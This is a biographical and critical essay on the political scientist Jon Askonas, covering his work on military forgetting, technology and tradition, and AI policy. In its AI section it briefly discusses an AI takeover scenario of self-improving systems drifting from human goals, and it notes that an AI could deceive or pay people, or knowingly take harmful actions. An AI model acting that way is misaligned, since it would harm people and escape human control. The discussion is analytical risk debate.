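# Jon Askonas: military scholar, politics professor and writer on technology and AI

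## Education, the Oxford thesis and the post at Catholic University, to 2021

Jon Askonas is an American political scientist who first studied how armies learn and forget, and later began writing about technology and AI. People who follow AI policy usually come across him through essays such as "Common Sense on AI" in *American Affairs*, or through the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a US technology-policy think tank formerly called the Lincoln Network, where he was a senior fellow. He has since taken leave from his university post to join the US State Department's Policy Planning Staff, which advises the Secretary of State on longer-term policy.

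Askonas trained in international relations. He earned a bachelor's degree in international politics, summa cum laude, from Georgetown University, then an MPhil (a master's degree) and a DPhil (a doctorate) from Oxford. He also worked at the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign-policy think tank, and at the US Embassy in Moscow. In 2017–2018 he held a predoctoral fellowship at the Clements Center for National Security at the University of Texas at Austin. The center's profile, *Jon Askonas*, lists support for his work from a Beinecke Scholarship, the Charles Koch Foundation, the Cyril Foster Fund and the Smith Richardson Foundation.

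The Catholic University of America hired Askonas, probably for the 2018–2019 academic year. In October 2017 he was still signing articles as a predoctoral fellow and doctoral candidate, but by 3 April 2019 he was signing as an assistant professor of politics at Catholic University, two months before he deposited his thesis.

### The Vietnam essays

During the Texas year Askonas wrote several essays on the Vietnam War for War on the Rocks, an online magazine on national security. In *A Vicious Entanglement, Part I* he introduced himself as a PhD student studying the Army's decision-making in Vietnam, and his research then dealt with how Army policies there affected what soldiers learned in the field. He took up the question of what happens to those lessons afterwards later, but the essays already contain a view of how armies improve.

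Askonas (2017), in *The Heroic Leader and the Better War from Vietnam to Afghanistan*, disputed a popular account of the Vietnam War. The historian Lewis Sorley had argued in *A Better War* that General Creighton Abrams, who succeeded General William Westmoreland as American commander in Vietnam, replaced Westmoreland's big-unit war of attrition with small-unit pacification and had effectively won the war by 1972. Askonas thought this gave Abrams far too much credit. Historians had since shown that counterinsurgency, the struggle against guerrillas for control of a population, was central to American strategy from the beginning, including under Westmoreland. Abrams could concentrate on small patrols partly because the North Vietnamese had suffered terrible losses in the Tet Offensive of 1968 and avoided big battles for a long time afterwards. The outcome also depended on political leaders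 in Washington, Hanoi and Saigon, over whom Abrams had little or no influence.

Askonas wrote that counterinsurgency campaigns usually improve in small steps rather than through a heroic general, and that organisational learning and experience matter as much as new doctrine from the top.

He then made a similar point about doctrine in a series of essays on Ken Burns and Lynn Novick's documentary *The Vietnam War*. In *A Vicious Entanglement, Part IV*, Askonas (2017) pointed out that by 1965 the Army already had a counterinsurgency field manual, dated 1963. West Point assigned Mao and the Vietnamese communist strategists Vo Nguyen Giap and Truong Chinh in 1962, and the French counterinsurgency theorist David Galula lectured at RAND and Harvard until his death in 1967. None of this was enough, because the North Vietnamese weren't following the standard insurgent strategy and kept changing what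 they did.

Askonas also notes in the essay that the Army gave its junior officers shortened command tours, six months in the field and six on staff, so that as many as possible would gain combat experience for the Cold War. He cites this only as a sign of optimism about a short war, but such a policy also affects learning, because it spreads experience widely while taking each officer away from his unit at about the time he has got to know the ground.

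In *A Vicious Entanglement, Part III*, Askonas also found that the doctrine had too little to offer an army whose local allies were weak or unreliable.

In Part IV, Askonas calls it a pernicious myth that bad leadership, doctrine, organisations or processes caused the American defeat in Vietnam. If he's right, a theory of military forgetting can explain why armies have to learn the same things twice, but an army that remembered every lesson from Vietnam could still lose the next war of that kind.

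### Why an army forgets

Askonas's doctoral thesis, *A muse of fire* (2019), takes its title from the opening of Shakespeare's *Henry V* and begins with a puzzle about incentives. Wars are expensive and fairly rare, so a state ought to want to keep the lessons it learns from them. Yet even very capable militaries routinely lose what the last war taught them. This is called organisational forgetting, an institution's loss of lessons it once learned and used.

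His explanation is organisational selection among military units. A war brings problems that no standing unit is designed to handle, so commanders set up joint task forces, which put people from several services under one commander for a particular mission, and ad hoc units built for a single task. On Askonas's account, these are the parts of the military that learn. When the war winds down, the military breaks them up as it demobilises and re-equips for whatever it expects next. The organisations that continue into peacetime are mostly the ones that learned less, so the military can forget what it learned without anyone deciding that it should.

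The argument holds only if the lessons are kept mainly in the unit, through its working relationships and shared habits. If a manual, or a sergeant returning to an ordinary battalion, could pass a lesson on well, the army would lose little by disbanding the unit that discovered it. The Vietnam essays suggest the same, since they describe good doctrine failing to produce an army that understands its war.

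The obvious rival explanation is that armies forget on purpose, through senior officers' decisions about what the last war meant. According to Murry (2016), in *The On-Going Battle for the Soul of the Army*, the Army created a Training and Doctrine Command to rebuild itself after Vietnam. General William DePuy, who led it, decided that Vietnam had nothing to teach, threw out its lessons and turned to preparing for a conventional NATO war in Western Europe. *Learning to Forget*, from Stanford University Press, follows counterinsurgency doctrine over five decades, from its decline in the 1970s to its return in Iraq and Afghanistan, and is largely about how military leaders use history.

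These two explanations are hard to separate because somebody decides which units to disband. Suppose that generals closed the counterinsurgency units because they wanted to abandon counterinsurgency and return to preparing for Europe. Their preference would then have caused the forgetting, with the closures only the means. Showing that selection was the cause requires cases in which leaders valued a lesson but lost it because its unit had gone, or disliked a lesson that lasted because its unit survived. Askonas seems to have moved towards this kind of test. In the summary of his 2021 Oxford talk for the Changing Character of War Centre, *Why the U.S. Military Forgets What It Learns in War*, the destruction of units is supposed to explain why some lessons last and others don't, which is a more specific claim than that lessons get lost.

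Askonas asks about capable great-power militaries but studies only one. The thesis has two cases, drawn from Vietnam and Iraq, and he reports that organisational selection has the strongest causal evidence. This ranks selection above other explanations for those cases but doesn't measure how much of the forgetting it accounts for. He had a third case by the time of the talk, which he gave online on 18 May 2021 according to Oxford's seminar listing, OxTalks (2021). That case came from the same two wars, so he still had no comparison with a different military.

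Both wars also involved a lot of counterinsurgency, which according to Murry is exactly the kind of fighting the Army wanted to move on from. Selection and deliberate choice would therefore tend to have the same effect in these cases. A better test would be a military that kept its wartime units and still forgot, or one that disbanded them and still remembered. Without such a case, the thesis offers a plausible mechanism with support from American history, but does not show how widely that mechanism applies.

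### The Asymmetric Warfare Group

Askonas next studied the Asymmetric Warfare Group, a US Army unit whose history he was writing for the Army by May 2021. The unit's closure looks much like an example of his theory. It was first reported in October 2020, more than a year after he deposited his thesis, so it wasn't part of his original evidence and is a useful case for testing his explanation.

The group grew out of efforts to counter improvised explosive devices, the home-made bombs that American troops met in Iraq after 2003. The Army activated it in 2006 to study enemy methods in the field and get the findings to commanders quickly. Peterson (2020), in *Army's Vaunted Asymmetric Warfare Group Is Closing Shop*, reported that the group rigorously selected senior sergeants and officers with combat experience, many from special operations. They went to the front, watched the fighting, and advised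 soldiers on immediate tactical problems. At its peak the group had about 400 people. It was based at Fort Meade in Maryland, had a $94 million urban training site in Virginia, and reportedly published 72 guides.

In 2011 the Army moved the group from the Army staff to the Training and Doctrine Command, where it became a full organisation of its own. Although the group now had a place in the permanent structure, the Army closed it ten years later. This is hard to explain with a simple version of Askonas's theory, in which wartime units are in danger because they are temporary.

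The group also looked beyond Iraq. As early as 2012 it began working on more sophisticated state opponents, with training in underground warfare and in the use of modified off-the-shelf drones. In its 2016 handbook on Russian methods, which drew on the fighting in Ukraine, the group warned that American forces depended so heavily on communications networks and GPS that even a short interruption could be disastrous. It recommended that troops return to basic methods of communicating with the aircraft supporting them.

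The Army planned to finish the shutdown by the middle of 2021 and to close the Rapid Equipping Force too, another unit from the post-2001 wars, which had bought and delivered equipment faster than the normal system could. It said it wanted the people and money for the operational force, to prepare for adversaries such as Russia and China, and that other Army organisations would take over the group's responsibilities. Oddly, about a week earlier the Pentagon had released a summary of its policy on irregular warfare (insurgencies and other fighting outside conventional battle) that warned against letting those skills atrophy.

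John Spencer, who chaired urban warfare studies at West Point's Modern War Institute, told Peterson that the closure was a mistake. He said the group had watched all kinds of enemies since its founding, and the Army's ordinary processes wouldn't be able to do what it did. He objected mainly that soldiers would no longer have seasoned observers beside them while they struggled to adapt. A former senior defense official said the work was important and should continue, but whether it needed this particular unit was a separate question. Some experts thought the Army could avoid duplication by combining its future-focused work.

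The former official's position makes sense if the group's knowledge can move to another office along with its files. Askonas's theory depends on Spencer's position, which makes sense if the knowledge is tied to the people and how they worked.

The closure partly fits the theory, since a purpose-built learning unit disappeared as the Army retooled for a different war. It fits badly in other respects, because the Army made a deliberate choice and gave its reasons publicly, and American troops were still deployed against insurgents in Iraq, Afghanistan and Syria. Most importantly, disbanding the unit didn't show that the Army had forgotten what the unit taught. Showing that would have meant picking one of its lessons, establishing that soldiers had used it, and then establishing that they had stopped, which nobody could have done in 2020.

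Paul J. Cook, a retired Army colonel with a doctorate in history from Temple University, gives a competing account of why the group closed in his history of it (Vernon Press, 2024). He argues that the two strongest influences on change in the Army are its idea of itself and its bureaucracy. In his view, the group had adapted well enough to the Army's new focus on modernisation, but the Army failed to see that a unit with origins in counterinsurgency was also useful in a time of strategic uncertainty, and so closed it. Because this explanation emphasises what senior leaders believed about the Army, it is closer to the view that the closure was a deliberate choice than to Askonas's account.

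### Catholic University and the two books

At Catholic University Askonas also became a fellow of the Center for the Study of Statesmanship, where he studied the connection between the republican tradition (the political thought of self-governing republics), technology and national security. Besides the book on forgetting, the center listed two sets of essays he was planning, one on the political and moral consequences of an all-volunteer military and the other on the link between AI research and authoritarian surveillance. By 2019 he was also publishing on technology in *The New Atlantis*.

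His defence writing in these years was sceptical of military spending and of ambitious foreign policy. Askonas (2019), in *The American Conservative*, argued that a growing Pentagon budget threatened the middle class. Military enlistment was rising in regions that had lost jobs to trade, he wrote, so places in Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin suffered both the economic decline and the casualties. Citing the *Federalist Papers*, he added that even the founders friendliest to federal spending had feared a large standing army and a heavy unfunded debt, and that an ever-growing military budget combined the two. In June 2020, in *Responsible Statecraft*, he criticised what H. R. McMaster, the former national security adviser, had said about foreign-policy restraint.

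Askonas kept a side interest in Russia, and in September 2019 he wrote the introduction to *Book Review Roundtable*, a discussion in the *Texas National Security Review* of Dmitry Adamsky's book *Russian Nuclear Orthodoxy*. The book documents how close the Russian Orthodox Church and the country's nuclear forces have grown since the 1990s, with chaplains on patrolling submarines and icons above the emergency controls of reactors. Askonas connected it to a 1977 RAND report by Jack Snyder, who had warned that Soviet planners, with their different history and organisations, might not behave as American game theory predicted. Askonas found Adamsky's evidence for the relationship overwhelming, but left open what would follow if the chain of command really came to see nuclear weapons in theological terms.

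The two books took longer. Their titles come from his biography at the university's Gibbons Institute. *A Muse of Fire*, which keeps the title and subtitle of his thesis, is about what happens to wartime innovations after the war ends. *The Shot in the Dark* was to be the first comprehensive history of the Asymmetric Warfare Group. The manuscript of *A Muse of Fire* was complete by May 2021, according to the biography for his Oxford talk, but FAI's *Jon Askonas* (2025), a profile dated January of that year, described him as still working on both books.

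By then Cook had already published a history of the unit, *A Shot in the Dark*, in January 2024. Its title differs from the one Askonas had announced only in the first word, and the subtitle is the same. Vernon Press's flyer for the book names Cook as the only author and mentions neither Askonas nor an Army commission, though the similar titles could mean that both works grew out of the same Army project.

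## The turn to technology and the Foundation for American Innovation, 2019 to 2023

Askonas began writing about technology while he was still studying the Army. In the summer of 2019, around the time he deposited his thesis, he published *All Activities Monitored* in *The New Atlantis*, a journal of technology and society. The piece reviews *Eyes in the Sky*, Arthur Holland Michel's book about a military surveillance system called Gorgon Stare. Like the Asymmetric Warfare Group, the system was a response to home-made bombs in Iraq. Congress would pay for almost anything that might stop them.

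### Surveillance at war and at home

Gorgon Stare used huge cameras on drones or other aircraft to film a city-sized area continuously. After a bomb went off, analysts could run the recording backwards to find the people who had planted it and every place they had visited. Algorithms followed individual cars and flagged odd driving, such as U-turns. Even at two frames a second, the files were so big that couriers at first carried them to the United States on hard drives. Civilian technology, including phone cameras, video game graphics chips, and cloud computing, finally made the system work.

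Police forces and companies then adopted similar systems. Ross McNutt, who had designed the Marines' version, started a business that watched the drug war in Ciudad Juárez from the air in 2009. From early 2016 the company flew its cameras over Baltimore with the police's knowledge but, at first, without the city government's. Askonas pointed out that police needed a warrant to put a GPS tracker on a car but could follow the same car from the air indefinitely without one.

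He accepted that the system had worked in Iraq and could be useful elsewhere, but he was bothered by who had decided to build it. The researcher who began the work got the idea from *Enemy of the State*, a 1998 thriller about government abuse of surveillance, so the builders knew from the start how people could misuse it. Askonas argued that most people feel technology develops along an inevitable path because a largely self-regulating elite makes the important decisions without them. He thought even the engineers feel carried along. He went too far in concluding that a small group of engineers had all but extinguished privacy around the world, since the review describes a handful of programs and some uses that companies were still planning.

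The winter before the review, Askonas (2019) had argued in *How Tech Utopia Fostered Tyranny* that Silicon Valley's good intentions and the ambitions of dictators lie on one spectrum. He wrote that people have conflicting desires, but technology companies design their products as if users arrive with settled ones that software only has to measure and satisfy. A man may want both a decent night's sleep and one more conspiracy video, and a system that chooses which desire to serve also helps decide what sort of man he becomes. A recommendation algorithm therefore persuades people as well as predicting what they'll do. His example of where this could lead was the Selfish Ledger, a 2016 concept video from a Google lab about software that would steer users towards goals they had chosen and might later make suggestions of its own.

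The second half of the essay is about repression. Watching videos, sorting photographs and tracking dissidents used to take a great many people, but tools for tagging friends in beach photos and ranking products meant that it took far less labor. IBM had announced a free database of more than a million racially diverse faces to make facial recognition less biased. Askonas wondered whether the Uighurs whom China had arrested using the technology were grateful for the lack of discrimination. He also complained that engineers cared little about who might use their work. Google's employees had refused to help the Pentagon with a military AI program, while Google, Apple and Microsoft gave machine-learning tools away to anyone, including the makers of revenge pornography.

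All this shows that a tool built for convenience can also serve a police state. The essay roughly concludes that repression is the tools' real purpose when it predicts that authoritarians will push them "toward their true ends", but the evidence doesn't show that.

In a footnote, Askonas objected to the term "artificial intelligence". He wrote that much of what went by that name was regression analysis, which students learn in a first statistics course, done at enormous scale. He thought people should resist the label, and used it himself only for the sake of the argument.

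The Center for the Study of Statesmanship listed Askonas's planned essays on AI and surveillance alongside his book on forgetting. The essays seem to extend his earlier work rather than mark a change of field. The military flew the Gorgon Stare surveillance system over Iraq, and police flew something similar over Baltimore. Because Askonas had studied how the Army adapted to Iraq, he was well placed to write about both military and domestic surveillance.

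### The Lincoln Network, later FAI

The Foundation for American Innovation works on innovation, governance, national security and education. It was still called the Lincoln Network when Askonas joined, and his author page at *Compact* lists him as a nonresident senior fellow under that name. He remained an assistant professor at Catholic University. The foundation posted the opening of his essay *How Stewart Made Tucker* (2022) as commentary on its site on 5 October 2022, and the opening of *Why Conservatism Failed* (2022) two days later, so he had probably joined by then. The essays are about television and tradition, respectively, and he treats both subjects as questions about technology.

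### "Reality: A Post-Mortem"

The television essay belongs to "Reality: A Post-Mortem", a series in *The New Atlantis* on why Americans no longer share a picture of the world. Askonas gave his answer in *What Happened to Consensus Reality?*, published in the spring of 2022. He used "consensus reality" to mean a shared sense of facts, expectations and concepts. He argued that powerful institutions, by then in decline, had produced what postwar Americans took for common sense.

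In his 2019 essay, Askonas had blamed the platforms for fanning conspiracy theories and social fracture. Now he wrote that the consensus had begun to break up before social media, for deeper economic and technological reasons. He therefore thought the usual remedies wouldn't work, including stricter content moderation, more fact-checking, and the federal "reality czar" that a *New York Times* article had suggested. He expected any attempt to restore the consensus by force to fail, and thought institutions would have to adapt to living without it.

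*Reality Is Just a Game Now*, from the same issue, is about why people seem to enjoy the fracture. Askonas argues that following politics had come to resemble a game in which players score points, hunt for clues and piece together a grand narrative. The essay opens with a mock party activity that uses seven disputed statements, including that Covid-19 escaped from a Chinese laboratory and that the real American founding was in 1619.

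*How Stewart Made Tucker* followed that summer. The comedian Jon Stewart spent a decade attacking the empty, staged balance of television news and trying to create something more authentic. According to Askonas, Stewart inadvertently helped make possible the success of Tucker Carlson, the conservative television host, and so got his wish in a form he would have hated. In a passage that RealClearBooks excerpted, Askonas recalls the media of the 1990s without nostalgia, as a torrent of slogans, logos and celebrity gossip that was about nothing except itself. Almost the only merit he grants it is that Americans shared it.

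In the fourth essay, *What Was the Fact?* (spring 2023), Askonas went back about five centuries. He argued that Western society had buried deep differences of conscience and faith and replaced them with facts, which didn't seem to depend on anyone's politics or philosophy. Facts are now losing their power to unite people, he argued, because there are so many of them. He used temperature as an example of how the experience of a fact has changed. People once read it off a thermometer, but now a computer collects it and an app displays it. If he's right that the trouble is too many facts, supplying more won't bring people back together, which fits his doubts about fact-checking. He called learning to live together in truth under these conditions perhaps the most serious moral challenge, but that doesn't explain how anyone would do it.

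A fifth essay, "An America of Secrets", came out in the summer of 2023, and *The New Control Society* (2025) later became the sixth.

### "Why Conservatism Failed"

In October 2022 Askonas applied the same thinking to his own side of politics in *Why Conservatism Failed*, published in the online political magazine *Compact*. The piece drew more debate than anything in the series.

American conservatives since William F. Buckley had presented themselves as defenders of tradition. Askonas called "tradition" a "usefully empty" word, because religious conservatives could take it to mean scripture, anti-communists the Constitution and libertarians the market. He thought the defence had failed because technology had destroyed the conditions that traditions depended on, not because the left had better arguments. He concluded that "a technological society can have no traditions".

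Askonas took the basic idea from Karl Marx. Earlier ruling classes wanted a stable society and held innovation back, but a class that lives by profit has to keep changing how things are made, and this changes everything else. Askonas thought such change would destroy traditions. In his account, people learn through a tradition what it means to be good at something, such as farming or playing the violin, and they gain material and social rewards for it. They spend years mastering it because they expect the institution to last and keep rewarding them. A new technology can make the skill pointless, shrink the reward, or let a careless person do just as well as a careful one. Fewer people then bother to learn, and speeches in favour of the tradition won't give them a reason to.

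The main example is fertiliser. For thousands of years farmers kept their soil fertile by rotating crops and keeping animals. The work demanded thrift, self-reliance and close attention to the land, and it shaped holidays, contracts, banking and religious life. During the Second World War the United States built plants to make ammonium nitrate for bombs. After the war the plants made it for fertiliser, and fertiliser prices collapsed. Farmers who used it grew more, the extra output pushed down crop prices, and farmers who kept to the old methods went bankrupt.

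The surviving farmers no longer needed crop rotation, so they planted only whatever paid best. They now needed some knowledge of organic chemistry and a licence to succeed. Children were less useful on a farm full of machines and toxic chemicals, so families had fewer of them, which left farmers short of workers at harvest. Askonas traced part of the demand for low-skilled immigrant labour to this shortage.

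The early steps of this argument are convincing because they don't depend on anyone's opinions. A farmer who loved the old ways and could defend them brilliantly would still have gone broke. The later steps are less convincing. Askonas mentioned that industrialisation and urbanisation were also shrinking farm families, but he gave no figures to separate their effect from that of fertiliser. He also granted that the new farming shared some virtues with the old. The example shows that one technology destroyed one set of practices, but not that a technological society can have no traditions.

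As in his thesis, Askonas looked for knowledge in working arrangements rather than in texts, and expected it to go when the arrangements did.

He thought digital technology had opened a further stage. Machine-learning systems trained on thousands of years of culture were beginning to write, draw, code and make music. Even if these systems never matched the best people, he thought they would take away the work through which beginners become good.

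He concluded that conservatives had to build because "we can no longer conserve". He argued that they should decide what a good life is, then develop technologies that make it easier to live one and restrain destructive ones. He called for "a serious program of technological development" but didn't name any technology it should produce.

### The critics and the reply

Alan Jacobs, a professor who writes about literature and Christianity, complained in *absolutizing and abstraction, conservation and piety* (2023) that he couldn't tell whether Askonas's "wild new technological practices" meant biotechnology, architecture or nothing at all. Askonas had urged his readers to take the path of the guerrilla, the upstart and the nomad. Jacobs noted that he and Askonas were both professors at American universities and asked in what sense either of them was a nomad.

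He also thought the central claim was false. He defined conserving as inheriting or discovering something of value, keeping it in good condition, repairing it when necessary and passing it on. He had done this all his adult life, with the manners he taught his son, the books he taught his students and the hymns and liturgy of his churches. Enslaved people in America, he argued, had created a cuisine out of West African food traditions in far worse conditions than modern conservatives face. Even rebuilding, he added, means conserving at least the memory of what stood there before. He asked what, specifically, he should be doing instead.

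The Acton Institute, a think tank concerned with religion and free markets, published a longer attack in its magazine *Religion & Liberty*, Christine Rosen's *The Death of Conservatism Is Greatly Exaggerated*. Rosen, a senior fellow at the American Enterprise Institute and a founding editor of *The New Atlantis*, found little new in Askonas's essay. She noted that Russell Kirk had described conservatism as a rout in the 1950s, and that Jacques Ellul and Neil Postman had written books on how technology erodes values. She also objected that conservatives don't regard traditions as fixed, since Edmund Burke accepted change as a law of nature and asked only that it come gradually.

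Some of Rosen's criticism is mistaken. She took Askonas's line about modernity liquidating traditions like underperforming factories as his definition of tradition, but he was describing what he thought modernity does to traditions. In his account, people within a living tradition can argue about its practices and adopt new ones. Her suggestion that his vision most resembles China is also strange, given that he had attacked Chinese surveillance in 2019 and criticised Marxist states in this essay for using technology to repress people.

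Her evidence that conservatives did confront technology is better. Leon Kass and Edmund Pellegrino had forced public arguments about cloning and embryo research. Roger Scruton, whom Askonas named as a defender of tradition, had run a farm in Wiltshire and helped start an apple festival to support small farms nearby. Parents had organised to keep smartphones away from their children. Given these examples, Askonas was unfair to write that conservatives at most wrung their hands. But he could answer that most of these efforts tried to slow or block a technology, whereas he had also accused conservatives of having no view on which technologies to build.

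Rosen then asked who would design the "serious program", who would enforce its rules and who would benefit. These questions are hard for Askonas in particular, because he had complained in his drone review about a small elite making technological decisions for everyone else.

Writing in *Mere Orthodoxy*, the theologian Kirsten Sanders doubted that technology could rebuild the traditions it had undone, as Askonas hoped. She compared his essay with Alasdair MacIntyre's *After Virtue*, which in 1981 had already described modern people as using fragments of moral traditions they no longer understood. MacIntyre had instead hoped for small communities that could keep moral life going.

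Askonas answered Jacobs in *Piety, Technology, and Tradition*, which FAI posted in part on 13 June 2023. He conceded that his original essay lacked specifics and blamed this largely on editing, because *Compact* had printed only half of his draft. He wrote that their real disagreements were over what counts as conserving a tradition and why technology makes traditions void.

In *absolutizing (slight return)*, Jacobs quoted and responded to the main passages of Askonas's reply. Askonas had called Jacobs's criticism individualistic, as if anyone who loved a thing could always save it. He had argued that "selection effects" hide a general decline, because the most faithful people gather in a few churches and schools that look healthier than the whole. He thought the question was whether the number of such people was rising or falling across society. He also distinguished traditions that grow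 organically from deliberate attempts to revive something long dead, and he counted the classical school movement, which he liked, as a revival.

The point about selection is a fair answer to Jacobs's examples. One professor handing on great books and hymns is little evidence of how many others do, and *Why Conservatism Failed* had listed churches, local newspapers, women's clubs and the Boy Scouts among the institutions whose decline sociologists had charted. But the point supports a weaker claim than Askonas had made. As Jacobs replied, "decreasing" doesn't mean "over", and if a tradition thrives anywhere, its members can share it with others. Jacobs considered the main dispute settled in his favour.

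Askonas could have avoided some of this trouble by sticking to a metaphor in his own essay. He had written there that where the topsoil of tradition is strained but not exhausted, a return to conservation might make it flourish again. That position is sensible, and it contradicts the claim that "we can no longer conserve".

The distinction between growth and revival is harder to settle. Jacobs rejected it as a Romantic mistake and sided with T. S. Eliot, who held that people can't simply inherit a tradition but have to work hard to obtain it. Jacobs thought this might be his most important disagreement with Askonas. If Eliot was right, a classical school is an ordinary case of conserving a tradition, and Askonas had excluded the best counterexamples to his argument by definition. Askonas has a point that a school founded to recover Latin is in a different position from one that never stopped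 teaching it, but the new school's tradition is no less real for the children who grow up in it.

The reply only partly met the demand for specifics. Jacobs welcomed a "slight parting of the curtain" on what Askonas wanted to build, but complained that Askonas had added another disaster, the burning of Troy, to his imagery. The passages Jacobs quoted from the reply don't address Rosen's question about who would be in charge of building.

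## Writing on AI and the move to the State Department, 2023 to 2026

Askonas did make some specific proposals, but they were about AI rather than tradition. They appeared in *Common Sense on AI* (2023), which he wrote with Samuel Hammond, FAI's senior economist. FAI posted the opening on 21 May, about three weeks before his reply to Jacobs, and *American Affairs* published the whole article that summer.

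Askonas and Hammond were responding to an open letter, signed by Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and others, that called for a six-month pause in training large AI models. Some leading researchers believed that advanced AI could destroy civilisation, while others, such as the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun, made fun of the idea. Askonas and Hammond wanted lawmakers to take the risks seriously without accepting the pause.

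### "Common Sense on AI"

The article sorts the risks into three kinds. The first is misuse. Criminals had already cloned a voice to fake a kidnapping and try to extort money from a family. The second is unintended harm, as when a biased system denies people loans, a car's autopilot fails, or a chatbot worsens someone's mental illness. The third is existential risk, the possibility that advanced AI destroys humanity or permanently takes control from it. In the usual scenario, AI systems design successively better ones until they are far more intelligent than people and have drifted from the goals people gave them.

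Askonas and Hammond gave two reasons for doubting that scenario. The first was that an AI would have to act beyond cyberspace, in a physical world where most critical systems still depend on manual work. They complained that theorists never explained how an AI would set up a factory for self-assembling nanobots, for example. This objection is fair for nanobots, but an AI could also act by paying or deceiving people, and the fake kidnapping in their own article needed little more than a convincing voice.

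Their other reason was that the older scenarios assumed a powerful AI that took its instructions literally. The best-known example is the paperclip maximiser, a machine that kills everyone to make more paperclips. Large language models understand context much better. If someone asks one to make paperclip production more efficient, it can work out that it shouldn't kill anybody. Askonas and Hammond thought that this understanding improved as models grew, and that better performance therefore seemed to improve alignment too, though they said the research was at an early stage.

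A better grasp of context makes the paperclip maximiser's kind of mistake less likely, but a model could still understand that an action is harmful and go ahead anyway. Earlier in the article, Askonas and Hammond wrote that the most advanced language models had proved very hard to understand or control reliably, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that alignment comes with performance.

Askonas and Hammond also argued that the case for drastic safety measures depends on tail risks, events with a very low probability and a very high cost, so even a slightly lower estimate of the probability makes an enormous difference to the expected cost. This is true, but so does a slightly higher estimate. Because the expected cost is the probability multiplied by the damage, lowering the probability from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000 halves the expected cost, and raising the probability to 4 in 1,000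 doubles it. This is a good reason to estimate the probability carefully, but it doesn't show that the probability is low.

Askonas and Hammond were most alarmed by the kind of government that might be needed to remove the risk entirely. AI brings economic and military advantages, so a country that stopped alone would fall behind, and a ban would have to be global. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had written in *Time* that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. They also cited the philosopher Nick Bostrom on "ubiquitous surveillance or a unipolar world order", and Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, on an "AI Leviathan", a worldwide regime in which AIs friendly to humans would tame or eliminate all the others. Askonas and Hammond found a global totalitarian order disturbingly plausible and thought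 that even small steps towards one would take away a great deal of freedom.

They then argued that such a government could make other disasters more likely. It would slow economic growth, and the apocalyptic talk used to justify it would discourage people from having children. An ageing society would innovate less and have fewer resources to deal with climate change. This argument has many steps, and they didn't estimate the probability of any of them. It also relies on an unlikely catastrophe, although they had warned against giving such catastrophes too much weight.

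The worry about freedom is more serious, because prominent people had discussed these measures. But it is mainly an objection to trying to eliminate the risk. A government can also try to reduce the risk through ordinary regulation, as Askonas and Hammond went on to propose.

They distinguished vertical AI development (building stronger models) from horizontal development (spreading existing models through the economy). They considered horizontal development comparatively low-risk and high-reward, and feared that regulating it would slow people working on defences. Their main example was spam. Companies such as OpenAI forbid spamming, so spammers would have to use openly available models, which in 2023 were several steps behind the best, while people building spam filters could use the better ones. That May, RealClearBooks excerpted a reply, *AI Will Make Spam Worse*, whose writer endorsed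 their general approach to AI risk but objected to their recommendations on spam, phishing and disinformation.

The filter-builders keep this advantage only if spammers can't get the strongest models. Meta had meant to give researchers controlled access to its LLaMA model, but somebody leaked it online a week after the announcement. Askonas and Hammond therefore wanted regulation to stop powerful models from going open source. Their other main proposals were about vertical development:

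- Companies would have to declare large training runs publicly and get approval before going ahead.
- The National Institute of Standards and Technology would help create industry standards for safety testing.
- Large AI companies would have to publish their interpretability and safety standards. (Interpretability research is the study of a model's inner workings.)
- The government would build a public computing cluster for interpretability research, which needs access to the largest models and millions of dollars, and which companies have little commercial reason to fund.

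These rules are fairly strict for an article so worried about the downsides of safety. The approval rule also has a problem that Askonas and Hammond had themselves raised. If a country that stops training large models falls behind its rivals, so does a country that often refuses permission to train them, and they didn't explain how a regulator should weigh this.

At the end of the article they complained that computer scientists dominated the debate, and asked for more scholars from their own fields, economics and international relations. They had a point about arms races, though, which international relations scholars had studied for decades.

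### In defence of innovation

Askonas was more hostile to caution in *Technological Stagnation Is a Choice*, a review of Vaclav Smil's book *Invention and Innovation* that FAI posted on 20 November 2023. Smil, who writes about energy and society, thinks innovation has slowed because the discoveries of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries were a one-time boost. The investor Peter Thiel blames the slowdown on society, including regulation and the bureaucratisation of science. Askonas sympathised with Smil when he started reading the book but sided with Thiel by the time he finished it.

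He went through Smil's examples of harmful inventions and asked what would have happened without them. The hardest to defend is leaded gasoline, since lead damages children's brains. Askonas cited an Italian study in which researchers put a distinctive isotope of lead into an entire region's gasoline and looked for it in people's blood. Gasoline accounted for 25 percent of lead exposure in the most industrialised urban areas and 8 percent in rural ones, much less than he thought popular accounts suggested. He argued that an early ban would probably have set aviation back by decades, because aircraft engines needed the additive. He still called its eventual removal an important victory for public health.

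He also returned to an example from *Common Sense on AI*. According to one study, car seats in the United States saved 57 children's lives in a year but prevented more than 8,000 births, because a third seat often means buying a bigger car. This comparison works only if a child who is never conceived counts as a loss in the same way as a child killed in a crash. Many people would deny that, and Askonas doesn't argue for it.

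His main argument uses Smil's pessimism against him. If mature technologies improve by only 1 or 2 percent a year, they become 1.65 to 2.7 times better in fifty years, so society should not give up much of that progress to unnecessary caution. But Askonas puts computing's growth at about 35 percent a year, which compounds to an improvement of more than three million times over fifty years, so his argument is weakest for AI. (Smil himself counts AI among the overhyped technologies, according to *Social and Physical Theories of Technological Stagnation*, a post on the blog Knowledge Problem.) Computing's faster growth could be one way to reconcile the review, which treats the creation of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a turn against innovation, with a proposal six months earlier for government approval of AI training, though Askonas doesn't make the connection.

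### "The New Control Society"

In *The New Control Society*, the sixth essay of "Reality: A Post-Mortem", Askonas was more worried about what AI regulation might do to the internet. The essay starts from the puzzle of why so many things have become uniform when the internet is supposed to have destroyed consensus. Upmarket coffee shops look alike from Sydney to Cleveland, most cars are now white, grey or black, and the favourite shooting spots in professional basketball have shrunk to the area near the hoop and the three-point line.

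His explanation is the protocol, a shared standard that lets parties connect and coordinate without a central authority. Early computing depended on mainframes, room-sized machines that users had to connect to and whose requirements they had to follow. But any computer that followed the protocols could join ARPANET, the research network built in the 1960s, without asking permission.

Askonas extends the idea to trade and government. He argues that the jumble of local rules and practices was always a bigger barrier to world trade than tariffs, and that trade grew as international bodies and trade associations agreed on how to size shipping containers, code goods and keep accounts. Many of these standards came from technical committees rather than legislatures.

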